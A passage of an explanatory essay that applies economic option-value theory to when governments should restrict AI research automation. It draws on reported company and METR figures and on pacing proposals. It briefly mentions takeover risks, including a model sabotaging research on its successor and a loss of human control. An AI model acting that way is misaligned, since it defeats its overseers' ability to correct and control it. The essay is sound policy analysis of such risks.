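# Option value and irreversibility in the timing of restrictions on AI research automation

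## The decision to restrict AI research automation now or later

AI research automation means AI systems doing the work of building better AI systems, from writing code to choosing which experiments to run. By the autumn of 2026, the leading American developers were publishing figures on how much of this work their systems do, and more than a thousand industry employees had asked the US government to help build the means of slowing it down. Here, a restriction means any binding limit on AI research automation, such as a full pause or a rule that companies keep a minimum share of their computing power for other uses. A government can impose a restriction now, on the evidence it has, or wait for better evidence. Economists have a theory of such choices, first developed for things like dams and wild land, which is based on the value of keeping a choice open until one knows more.

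### How AI research could speed itself up

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), researchers developing a new model design an improvement, write tests for it and the software to try it at scale, look for bugs and misbehaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to the main training run. Almost every step uses computing power, the capacity of the specialised chips in a company's data centres. The same chips can train a new model, run an experiment or do inference, which means running a finished model to answer customers' requests, so chip time used for one of these is unavailable for the others.

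Once AI systems do part of AI research, a feedback loop becomes possible in which better systems do more research, which in turn produces better systems. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 uses the term recursive self-improvement (RSI) only for a loop that needs no human.

A loop of this kind does not necessarily make progress ever faster. Suppose that doubling some measure of capability takes 12 months, and that each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every doubling needs the same amount of research, the next takes 6 months, the one after that takes 3, and the whole infinite series fits within two years. But if the easy ideas are gone and the next doubling needs twice as much research, it takes 12 months again, and progress continues at the same pace. If it needs three times as much, it takes 18 months and progress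 slows. In its review of the evidence, the think tank IFP allows for the middle case, in which full automation might only sustain the current trend.

Bottlenecks also limit how much automation can speed up research. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up part of a process helps only until the slow parts dominate. If coding takes 60% of a project's time and becomes ten times faster, the project still takes 46% as long as before, making it a little over twice as fast. Even instantaneous coding would leave the other 40%. At Anthropic, human review has already become the constraint as the company's Claude models write more of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink.

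### What the measurements show

Anthropic built an index from its internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded the work on a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4 ("leads"), the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher, and none of it reached AL5.

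OpenAI announced on 6 September that, by its own measurements, it had an "automated research intern". This is a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities, and over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

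OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November reported that agents' unaided success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of work, with agents completing 79% of jobs monitoring a training run but 25% of those writing code for inference systems. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports the company's caution that some of the rise may also come from researchers giving agents different tasks than before. It also says that OpenAI's staff credit people with most of the core ideas in the latest models, though some who work on pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, said they had developed ideas together with the company's coding agent.

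All these figures describe how much work AI does, but a company could hand over a quarter of its research labour to AI without its models improving any faster. The most direct attempt to measure the speed of progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data. It found that the company's scores on a combined benchmark index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

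Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the 1.9 estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index also covers mainly tasks with answers that are easy to check. Outsiders have to take a good deal on METR's word, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact, removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

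Other measurements show much less acceleration. IFP notes that Epoch AI's independent benchmarking had found no recent speedup as of August 2026. OpenAI's own version of Epoch's index puts the company's progress since August 2025 at 16.4 points a year, about a sixth faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch estimates for the frontier since late 2024. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed the research literature and concluded that systems can, in limited settings, get better at producing their own next improvements, but that the studies do not establish reliably accelerating self-improvement.

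Part of the disagreement is over which models to count. Thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* observes that someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has been steady apart from a single jump with Anthropic's Mythos model. The newest internal models make that argument hard to defend. The post also traces how the estimate rose as such models came in, from at least 1.5 times in Anthropic's system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for Opus 5.5 in September, to about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5, and then to METR's 1.9. If that is right, the public record is months out of date, and a government that waits for independent confirmation will get it late.

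Anthropic's early-warning threshold for this kind of acceleration already provides a small example of the difficulty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold by then.

### Four kinds of restriction

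The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the most detailed set of proposals, *How to pace the US frontier*, in August 2026. The group uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI systems above a given level of capability are created. It tentatively proposes four kinds of restriction, based on about a week's work.

The simplest restriction is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including internal ones. A government could enforce it by requiring companies to use all their computing power on inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. The group regards this as a stopgap. Companies might prepare training data in advance for when the pause ends, and human engineers would keep making inference more efficient.

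A milder version would set minimum shares of each company's computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Since regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, the group would have companies publish the code and results of whatever they run on the safety share, with limited exceptions. A company that used that share to get ahead would then be paying for work that its rivals could also use. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development computing power for safety, according to Mint. The proposed 25% is a share of all of a company's computing power, which is a larger total.

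OpenAI's experience suggests why a limit on total computing power might be more effective than a limit on one model. In August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company confined Astra to more secure research environments. Over the following week, Astra's share of the chips used in one type of training fell by 59%, and about 85% of what it freed went to other models.

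Another option is to leave chips unrestricted but allow an AI system to do or assist AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The faster models improve, the more this rule would hold companies back. If progress is slow, a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement is possible have less reason to object. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage the research that produces its successor. However, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and the group thinks that would take some iteration.

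The group would ideally like a legal cap on assessed risk. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the chance that a company's operations lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control, and the law would forbid the company to exceed a set figure. A company could then go faster wherever it could show that doing so was safe. But the scheme depends entirely on judgement. Companies would pressure the assessors, and a hostile government could use the assessments to punish a firm it disliked, which is harder to do with a rule about percentages of chips.

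### Who asks for pacing, and who refuses

In July 2026 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They asked for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown, which matters for the timing of restrictions. IFP counts over 1,300 signatories. It identifies three claims behind the request, that full automation is close, that it would be dangerous, and that building the option to pace is a good response, and notes that the letter does not specifically justify any of them.

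OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called in September for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", in which he called for government regulation and asked the industry to back a broader slowdown. By early December he had published a second part that lays out five elements for legislation, according to thezvi, in *AI #197*. Paul Christiano, a researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, argues in the lectures that make up Christiano and Wiblin (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down sharply later.

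President Donald Trump rejected Amodei's call within days. Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Trump dismissed the fears as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Among executives, Sam Altman of OpenAI favoured a slower pace but, like Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, argued that companies would manage it themselves. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta preferred to rely on independent evaluators.

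Even people who want a restriction disagree about when it should start. The AI Futures Project's members are confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, and their median forecasts for that milestone fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing today. Some think doing so would be clearly good in expectation, while others think it would be neutral or weakly good.

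### Expected value, hazard rates and the problem of timing

Whether a choice is "good in expectation" depends on its expected value, which is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. In an invented example, a restriction does 10 units of harm to a country for certain but removes a danger that would do 500 units of harm if it struck. If the chance of the danger is 4%, the expected harm without the restriction is 20 units, so the restriction is worth having. At 1%, the expected harm is only 5 units, so it isn't. Waiting for evidence is appealing because the answer changes at 2%, and nobody can at present tell a 1% danger from a 4% one in this field.

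Waiting to impose restrictions also carries risk. The hazard rate expresses this risk as the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The AI Futures Project's example of a risk cap, 1% per company per month, is a limit on a hazard rate. A company that ran at exactly that limit for a year would have a 0.99¹², or about 89%, chance of avoiding a catastrophe, so its risk over the year would be a little over 11%. Three companies at the limit would have a combined risk of about 30% if their risks were independent. The AI Futures Project calls the 1% figure enormously high and contrasts it with the American aviation regulator's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour for a catastrophic failure. At that limit, an aircraft flying continuously for a month would have a less than one in a million chance of such a failure.

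The hazard rate determines how much risk a delay adds. At 0.1% a month, waiting six months adds about 0.6 percentage points to the total risk; at 1% a month, it adds nearly 6. The rate is unlikely to stay constant if AI systems become more capable during the delay.

The evidence on AI research automation is incomplete, and much of it comes from the companies whose conduct is in question. More evidence should follow, since Anthropic plans to publish its index regularly and OpenAI has promised to keep reporting. According to Inc. Russia, AISI told the British prime minister in November that a substantial acceleration could come as early as 2027, but that it did not know when it would come or how large it would be. So there is a case for deciding later. But unchecked acceleration could end in a loss of control that no later government could reverse, and a country that restricts the research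 could lose its lead over its rivals, or its researchers and investors, and might not get them back. A single comparison of expected values, based on today's probabilities, leaves out what governments could still learn and whether it would then be too late to act on it.

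## Quasi-option value and real option value

Two papers showed how to include later learning in such a comparison. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered the development of wild land. They took up Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had ignored uncertainty. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. A government can spare a forest now and still cut it down later, but it can't get the forest back after cutting it down. Henry used the term "irreversibility effect" for the way that expecting to learn more favours the choice that keeps more later choices open.

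### Wild land and the trouble with averages

In the model, a government decides in each of two periods how much of a tract of wild land to develop. Land developed in the first period stays developed. The government knows the benefits of developing and preserving the land in the first period but not in the second, perhaps because nobody has yet tested the local plants for medicinal use. Benefits are proportional to area, so the government does best by developing either the whole tract or none of it.

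Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, make a further assumption that they call very important, which is that the government learns the truth between the two periods whether or not it has developed anything. They think this assumption of learning by waiting suits wild plants, because people discover their uses through research rather than by building on their habitat.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of its handbook on cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the result with a forest that may hold valuable genetic information. Preserving the forest through both periods is worth 320 if it does and 60 if it doesn't. Preserving it now and clearing it for farmland later is worth 140 in either case. Suppose that the two outcomes are equally likely and that clearing the forest at once is worth 200. An analyst who averages the two values of preserving it through both periods gets 190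 and clears the forest. But a government that will know by the second period what the forest holds can keep it if it is valuable (320) and clear it if it isn't (140), so preserving it today has an expected value of 230. The analyst's average is too low because it counts the bad case at 60, when the government would clear the forest and get 140.

Michael Hanemann's definition puts this in general form. Write d = 1 for developing the tract now and d = 0 for preserving it, B₁ and B₂ for the benefits in the two periods, θ for the unknown fact and E for the expected value. If the government will learn nothing before the second period, preserving now is worth

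N(0) = B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]},

because it will have to pick one use of the land on the strength of averages. If θ comes to light first, preserving now is worth

L(0) = B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}],

because it can then pick the better use in each case. Quasi-option value is L(0) − N(0), the gain from learning before an irreversible step, given that the government does not take the step now. It can't be negative, since the average of the better results is at least as large as the better of the two averages (an instance of Jensen's inequality). Developing now is worth B₁(1) + E[B₂(1, θ)] with or without learning, as nothing the government finds out afterwards can change what it does. The prospect of learning therefore raises the value of preserving and leaves the value of developing where it was. A calculation that replaces every uncertain outcome by its average misses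 the increase, and so leans towards the irreversible step.

None of this requires risk aversion, the preference for a sure 50 over a coin toss for 100 or nothing. The calculation gives bad outcomes no extra weight. Fisher and Hanemann add that it works equally well if one measures benefits in utility, which would already reflect any risk aversion. The argument therefore differs from the usual case for caution when the stakes are high, and even a government that preferred risk would have the same reason to wait.

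An older idea with nearly the same name does depend on risk aversion. In 1964 the economist Burton Weisbrod observed that people may pay to keep a park open even if they will probably never visit it. Economists later defined this "option value" as the most a person would pay in advance, while unsure whether they will want the park, minus the average benefit they can expect from it. It can be positive or negative, according to the OECD, and it would exist even if nobody ever learned anything.

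### An invented example of launching or holding

In an invented example, a government can either let companies launch AI research automation without restriction or hold it back for one period. A launch brings a gain of 20 in the first period. In the second period, automation brings a gain of 100 if things turn out well or a loss of 300 if they turn out badly, and the chance of the bad outcome is 20%. Nobody can undo a launch. Holding yields nothing in the first period, after which the government may launch or go on holding. The units are arbitrary, and the example assumes that holding does no lasting damage.

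On average, the second period after a launch is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20, so launching now is worth 20 + 20 = 40. If the government expects to learn nothing, it should launch now. Holding is worth only 20, because the government would launch in the second period anyway and would have given up the first period's gain.

If the government learns which case it is in before the second period, it will launch in the good case and keep holding in the bad one. Holding is then worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, twice as much as launching. The quasi-option value is 80 − 20 = 60, and including it changes the decision from launching to holding.

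How much this matters depends on the chance of the bad outcome:

| Chance of the bad outcome | Launch now | Hold, learning nothing | Hold, learning the truth | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 80 | 95 | 15 |
| 10% | 80 | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| 20% | 40 | 20 | 80 | 60 |
| 40% | −40 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

A government that considered only averages would launch if the chance were below 30%. One that expected to learn the truth in time would launch only if the chance were below about 6.7%. Between these thresholds, the prospect of learning changes the decision from launching to holding. At 40%, the quasi-option value is still large but doesn't change what the government does today, because averages alone already favor holding.

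At 5%, launching is better by 5, even though it is irreversible and learning would be worth something. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of a step, which one then weighs against the costs as usual, so an irreversible step can still be right. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) repeated the point in *Quasi-Option Value*, in reply to the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of preserving. Quasi-option value can't be negative, but the net advantage of holding can be, as in the 5% row, where it is −5.

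They describe quasi-option value as a shadow tax on development, a charge that exists only in the calculation. An official who works with averages will still choose correctly after subtracting this charge from the value of the irreversible step. At a 20% chance of disaster, the charge is 60, which reduces the value of launching from 40 to −20. Holding is worth 20, so it is ahead by the correct margin of 40.

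Quasi-option value can exceed the value of information, which is what a decision maker would pay to learn the truth. In the example, the government would launch and expect 40 without the information, and would hold and expect 80 with it, so the information is worth 40. Quasi-option value is larger, at 60, because it compares holding with the information to holding without it. Fisher and Hanemann therefore call it a conditional value of information, which is never smaller than the unconditional one.

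The example assumes that the government learns the whole truth, and imperfect evidence would be worth less. It also allows only two choices. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of the conclusions need changing when a government can choose any level of development between none and all.

### How large the correction is in practice

Fisher and Hanemann applied the method to a real plant, using partly hypothetical figures. A search high in the Sierra de Manantlán in Jalisco, Mexico, had found a wild relative of corn that is perennial and immune to several major viruses. If breeders could produce a perennial commercial corn from it, corn would be cheaper to supply. Developing the land before the search would have eliminated that possibility.

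They gave preservation a 25% chance of any benefit, with a maximum of $6.82 billion, and development a 90% chance, with a maximum of $7 billion. Development's average benefit in the second period was much higher, at $3.111 billion against $0.763 billion, but the quasi-option value was still $328 million. Developing immediately therefore made sense only if its first-period benefit exceeded preservation's by more than $328 million. An official who relied on averages would have gone ahead for any first-period advantage.

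Few estimates come from actual decisions, and those the OECD chapter collects vary widely. Bulte and colleagues (2002) found that the correction justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but that it mattered considerably less than conventional valuation questions, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The compensation respondents implicitly wanted for committing immediately, instead of taking another year to learn about the benefits, was more than 75% of the average amount they would pay for the improvement. Neither result gives much guidance on how large the correction would be for a new technology.

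Analysts sometimes make the mistake of adding quasi-option value to the other benefits of preservation, such as timber or tourism. In the invented example, the 80 from holding already includes the full value of learning, so adding 60 would count the gain twice. Freeman had already argued that quasi-option value is a result of a properly structured analysis, not an input to it, and Fisher and Hanemann agreed with him on this point. It is useful for correcting an analysis that ignored learning.

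### The investment threshold of Dixit and Pindyck

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck came to the same problem from finance. An investor who may build a factory at any time holds something like a stock option, which is the right but not the obligation to buy a stock at a fixed price. Building the factory uses up that option, and in their 1994 book, which made the approach widely known, they argue that its loss is a cost of investing like any other. Real option value is the extra value of being free to choose when to take an irreversible step, compared with having to decide now or never.

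One of the book's simplest cases is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever, starting at once. A widget sells for $200 today. From next year the price will be either $300 or $100 for good, with equal probability, and the interest rate is 10%. Building now has an expected net value of $600, so an investor who could not wait would build. Waiting a year and building only if the price has risen is worth $773 in today's money. The real option value is the difference, $173.

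Prices seldom settle down after a year, and an investor who has waited once can wait again. Dixit and Pindyck therefore let the project's value, V, follow a geometric Brownian motion, which means that it changes by random percentages whose average and spread stay the same over time:

dV = αV dt + σV dz

Here α is the average growth rate, dz is a random shock, and σ is the volatility, roughly the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change. The owner of a finished project also receives a yearly payout, a fraction δ of its value, which an investor who is still waiting does not. If the investor is risk-neutral, the project's growth and payout together must equal the interest rate r, so α = r − δ.

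Let F(V) be the value of holding the right to invest at a cost I. The right pays nothing while the investor waits, so its own value has to grow at the interest rate on average. Written out, this condition is

½σ²V²F″ + (r − δ)VF′ − rF = 0.

The solution that fits the problem is F = AVᵝ, where A is a constant and β is the root greater than 1 of the equation ½σ²β(β − 1) + (r − δ)β − r = 0. Now let T be the project value at which the investor should stop waiting. At T the right must be worth exactly what investing brings, so ATᵝ = T − I. The two must also rise at the same rate there, so βATᵝ⁻¹ = 1, since otherwise a slightly higher or lower threshold would do better. Combining these conditions gives

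T = β/(β − 1) × I.

With interest and payout rates of 4%, the equation for β reduces to β(β − 1) = 0.08/σ². At 20% volatility the right-hand side is 2, so β is 2, and the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. At 40% volatility β falls to about 1.37, and the required value rises to about 3.7 times the cost. The project's value has no tendency to grow in either case, so the investor waits only to see whether it rises or falls.

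Suppose the project costs 100 and is now worth 150. Investing at once brings 50, but the right to wait is worth about 56 at 20% volatility and about 79 at 40%, so waiting is better even though the ordinary rule is to invest whenever the net value is positive. Raising the payout rate from 4% to 8% would make waiting more expensive and lower the multiple at 20% volatility from 2 to about 1.4.

These multiples don't carry over directly to AI research automation. A value that follows a geometric Brownian motion moves in small steps that the investor can watch, and it never drops below zero, so the investor can't lose more than the cost of the project. A loss of control could be sudden and could do far more harm than losing the whole investment. The more general lesson is that a positive expected value may not be enough to justify an irreversible step, and that the expected value required is higher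 when there is more uncertainty that waiting will reduce.

### Bernanke's bad news principle

*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke 1980) gives a rule that needs less mathematics. An investor should commit now only if the gain lost by waiting exceeds the chance that next period's news will show the commitment to be a mistake, multiplied by the average size of the mistake. In the invented example, waiting loses the first period's gain of 20. The chance of a mistake is 0.2 and its average size is 300, which gives 60. Because 20 is less than 60, the government should hold.

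The good outcome does not enter this rule. If it were 1,000 instead of 100, launching now would be worth 760 and holding 800, so holding would still be ahead by 40. If the bad outcome were −600 instead of −300, the margin would rise to 100. Only the severity and likelihood of bad news affect the choice between acting now and waiting. Maoz (2004), in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*, explains that the investor collects the profits that follow good news under either policy, so they cancel out. In the widget factory example, a good price of $400 instead of $300 would likewise add $500 to the value of both building now and waiting, and the difference would stay at $173.

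Expected value is therefore a poor guide to timing. With the good outcome of 1,000, launching has an expected value of 760, but the government should still wait. Another project brings 20 in the first period, then either a gain of 10, with a probability of 80%, or a loss of 90. Its expected value is only 10, but the government should launch at once because holding is worth 8. Bernanke also notes that uncertainty which will not diminish soon has no effect on the decision, since a government gains nothing by waiting for evidence it does not expect to get.

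Bernanke wanted to explain why investment across an economy sometimes stops and then surges. His main example is an energy-importing country whose suppliers have formed a cartel. Its firms can build machines that use a lot of energy, which pay best if the cartel collapses, or machines that save energy, which pay better if it lasts. Both kinds earn something whatever happens, and uninvested resources earn nothing. Yet firms may build neither for a while, because either choice could prove wrong. Bernanke describes a case in which raising every return at least tenfold, but by very different factors, would probably stop investment altogether.

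*Investment under Uncertainty* reports experiments in which students and professional traders made decisions broadly consistent with the principle. Maoz also concludes that a regulation that reduces only very high profits, such as a price ceiling well above the level at which firms start to invest, makes a project less valuable without changing when a firm should begin it.

The good outcome cancels out only if waiting does not reduce it. If holding for a period reduced it by a tenth, holding would be worth 72 instead of 80 in the invented example, which is still better than launching. But if the good outcome were worth more than 500, the government should launch now, because the lost tenth and the first period's gain would together outweigh the danger. People who disagree about how much AI research automation could achieve would then have reason to disagree about timing as well.

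### How the two values are related

Fisher (2000) argued that quasi-option value and real option value are the same, but Mensink and Requate (2005), in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, pointed out flaws in his proof. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, set out the precise relation between the two values. Quasi-option value is the value of learning to a decision-maker who preserves. Real option value is the net gain from preserving when the decision-maker will learn.

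*What's the Option?*, the working-paper version (Traeger 2013), derives quasi-option value and real option value from the same few quantities. In the invented example, launching now is worth 40, never launching is worth 0, and postponing is worth 20 without learning and 80 with it.

| Quantity | What it compares | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Net present value | Launching now with never launching | 40 − 0 = 40 |
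| Simple option value | Postponing without learning with never launching | 20 − 0 = 20 |
| Quasi-option value | Postponing with learning with postponing without it | 80 − 20 = 60 |
| Real option value | The best choice when one can wait and learn with the best choice now or never | 80 − 40 = 40 |

Both values lead to the right decision if used correctly. A government using quasi-option value should add the simple option value to it, and launch now only if the total is smaller than the net present value. Here the total is 60 + 20 = 80 and the net present value is 40, so the government should wait. A government using real option value should wait whenever that value is positive, and otherwise decide by the ordinary net present value.

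The quasi-option value and the real option value differ by the effect of postponing without learning anything. If the government does this, it ends up with 20 instead of the 40 from launching now. Mensink and Requate call this change of −20 the pure postponement value. Adding it to the quasi-option value of 60 gives the real option value, 60 − 20 = 40.

This simple sum works only when waiting is best for someone who will learn and launching is best for someone who must decide now or never. At a 5% chance of disaster it would give 15 − 20 = −5, but the true real option value is zero, because nobody has to use the freedom to wait. At 40% it would give 60 + 40 = 100. The true figure is 60, since a government that had to decide now or never would already refuse to launch and so avoid the expected loss of 40. Traeger's general formula covers all these cases:

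real option value = quasi-option value + simple option value − max(NPV, 0) − min(H, 0)

NPV is the net present value, and H is the value of holding with learning minus the value of launching now.

One of Traeger's examples shows that a decision maker can be too impatient to wait even when learning has value. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or 0, with equal chances, so its net present value is 1. Let b be today's value of a unit of benefit in the next period. Postponing is worth b without learning and 1.5b with it, so the quasi-option value is 0.5b. If b is 0.9, postponing with learning is worth 1.35, and the decision maker should wait. If b is 0.6, it is worth only 0.9, and the project should start now, although learning would still be worth 0.3.

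The terminology can still mislead readers. The OECD chapter at one point defines quasi-option value more narrowly, as the value of waiting minus the better of developing now and preserving forever. In the invented example, this is 80 − 40 = 40, which is the real option value. Two studies of the same decision could therefore report quasi-option values of 60 and 40 with no arithmetical error in either.

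Traeger considers real option value the more straightforward decision rule, but thinks quasi-option value, used with the simple option value, shows the trade-off better. For restrictions on AI research automation, separate figures for the gain from learning and the loss from delay are probably more useful, because people dispute them for different reasons. Someone who thinks governments would learn little from another year of waiting will put the 60 lower, while someone who worries about a country's lead will put the 20 higher. When a launch is worth making on current evidence, holding is better only if the gain from learning exceeds the loss from delay.

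## Which choice counts as waiting, and what counts as irreversible

In the launch-or-hold example, launching AI research automation was irreversible by assumption, and the government could lift a hold without loss. Someone who thinks restrictions are hard to lift can apply the same theory and reach the opposite conclusion, that the government should postpone the restriction.

### A new law as the irreversible step

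In *The Value of Waiting*, Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, argues against passing AI bills early. He is responding to the "pacing problem", the worry that technology changes faster than law, and thinks a widening gap is often a reason to wait. Regulators, he says, have a real option much like an investor's, because they can act now or wait until they know more. If passing a law uses up that option, the law needs more than a small net benefit to be worth passing now, just as Dixit and Pindyck's investor needs more than a positive net value before building.

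Rinehart's argument has four premises. The first is that regulators don't yet know which problems AI will cause. The second is that they will find out by watching where problems arise. The third is that existing law can deal with those problems in the meantime, for which he cites more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, along with consumer protection, product recalls and the courts. The fourth, which he leaves unstated, is that a law is hard to undo. If a legislature could repeal a bad law immediately and easily, it would lose no flexibility by passing one.

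In its comments to the White House science office, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) says regulators should gather evidence before they impose "irreversible regulatory costs". One reason it gives is path dependence, meaning early rules shape an industry long after they become obsolete. Its example is American telecommunications regulation in the 1980s and 1990s, which it says delayed digital networks and mobile phones. It also quotes Gus Hurwitz and Geoffrey Manne, who observe that a bad rule keeps the force of law, unlike a bad product, which fails when customers reject it.

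These reasons suggest that laws are hard to undo, but they don't show that laws are permanent. ICLE notes that Colorado changed the starting date of its own AI law. It also recommends that future AI regulations include sunset provisions, which end a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. The case for waiting to adopt a rule is much weaker if the rule has a sunset provision than if it is permanent.

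ICLE's model for AI policy is commercial spaceflight. It explains that under a 2004 law, Congress barred safety regulations for the industry until 2023 unless a serious incident occurred. That exception matters because a crash would kill a few people and leave Congress free to regulate the next flight. Rinehart says that detection is more important than prevention for existential risks, but this also depends on someone detecting the danger while there is still time to act.

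### Further automation as the irreversible step

People who favour caution see developing the technology as the irreversible step. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns about a technology both by developing it and by waiting, but can't return to a lower level of technology after reaching a higher one. Restraint now is valuable because it preserves the option of halting later if people learn that going further is too dangerous. Here the developer holds the option and uses it up by going ahead.

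*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains why a government that doesn't restrict AI now might be unable to do so later. Researchers can't reliably predict when a system will become dangerous, so a government that waits for a clear sign may get it only after someone has trained the dangerous system. Chips also become harder to track as they spread. And AI systems that automate much of AI research could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on hardware. By the proposal's estimate, if research continues, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors must monitor would fall threefold each year, for example from 9,000 chips today to 1,000 in two years.

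This argument also has an unstated premise. It treats a restriction as something a government can lift later with little lasting damage, so that only going ahead closes anything off. The two positions look like this side by side:

| | A law is the irreversible step | Automation is the irreversible step |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the option | Regulators | Developers, or a government that can restrain them |
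| What uses it up | Passing a binding rule | Building more capable systems |
| What counts as waiting | Leaving the law as it is | Leaving the technology as it is |
| What people learn meanwhile | Which harms occur in practice | Whether the next step is safe |
| What has to be easy to undo | Further automation | The restriction |

Neither position follows from the theory alone. Even *Technology Speed Limits*, which assumes that technology is irreversible, considers the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight. It argues that more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and that building them had taught people a lot.

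Some advocates of caution want the means to halt AI development to be in place before anyone decides to halt it. Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Canadian parliamentarians that the world should build the technical, institutional and legal means to halt frontier development, and that having such an off-switch would not mean shutting AI down (testimony on openparliament.ca). Bullock and Winter (2026) likewise want governments to prepare to regulate but avoid heavy regulation for now.

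Treating regulation as an option doesn't have to mean delaying it. *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Gibson and Tang (2025), treats AI regulation as an investment that contains options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it. Gibson and Tang start from much the same theory as Rinehart, but they conclude that policymakers should err on the side of caution, because the possible harm is near-existential and standard cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to assessing it. Their proposal depends on the option to abandon regulation, and they call for continuous monitoring and a willingness to reopen decisions when new evidence arrives. Rinehart's fourth premise fails if governments have that willingness, but without it, Gibson and Tang's flexible regulation would be permanent in practice.

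Critics of AI companies invoke the precautionary principle, while the industry prefers the innovation principle. Kaivanto (2025) argues that the two are compatible in their weak forms, since each requires a government to count both the losses from wrongly blocking a technology and the losses from wrongly allowing it.

### Irreversibility as a loss of later choices

Let C(a) be the set of choices that will still be open later if a government takes action a today. Action a is more irreversible than action b if C(b) contains every choice in C(a) and at least one more. For example, clearing a forest for farmland is more irreversible than preserving it, because preserving it leaves both forest and farmland as later choices, while clearing it leaves only farmland.

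The definition can't rank every pair of actions. Suppose launching AI research automation removes the choice of keeping AI at its present level, and restricting it removes the choice of keeping a country's lead. Each action then leaves open a choice that the other removes. The irreversibility effect favours the action that keeps more choices open. Neither does here, so someone has to judge what the lost choices are worth.

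Environmental law faces a similar difficulty. Sunstein (2008) writes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that "we are often dealing, then, with irreversibilities, not irreversibility". Cutting greenhouse gas emissions avoids lasting damage to the climate but takes capital that nobody can recover. A court order against a logging road protects a forest but may keep crews from removing diseased trees before the infection spreads.

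Sunstein suggests that reversibility is a continuum, and that it is useful to ask what restoring the earlier state would cost and how long it would take. Three degrees of reversibility are worth distinguishing for the timing of restrictions.

Launching in the invented example was impossible to undo. At a 20% chance of the bad outcome, launching was worth 40, compared with 80 for holding until the truth was known.

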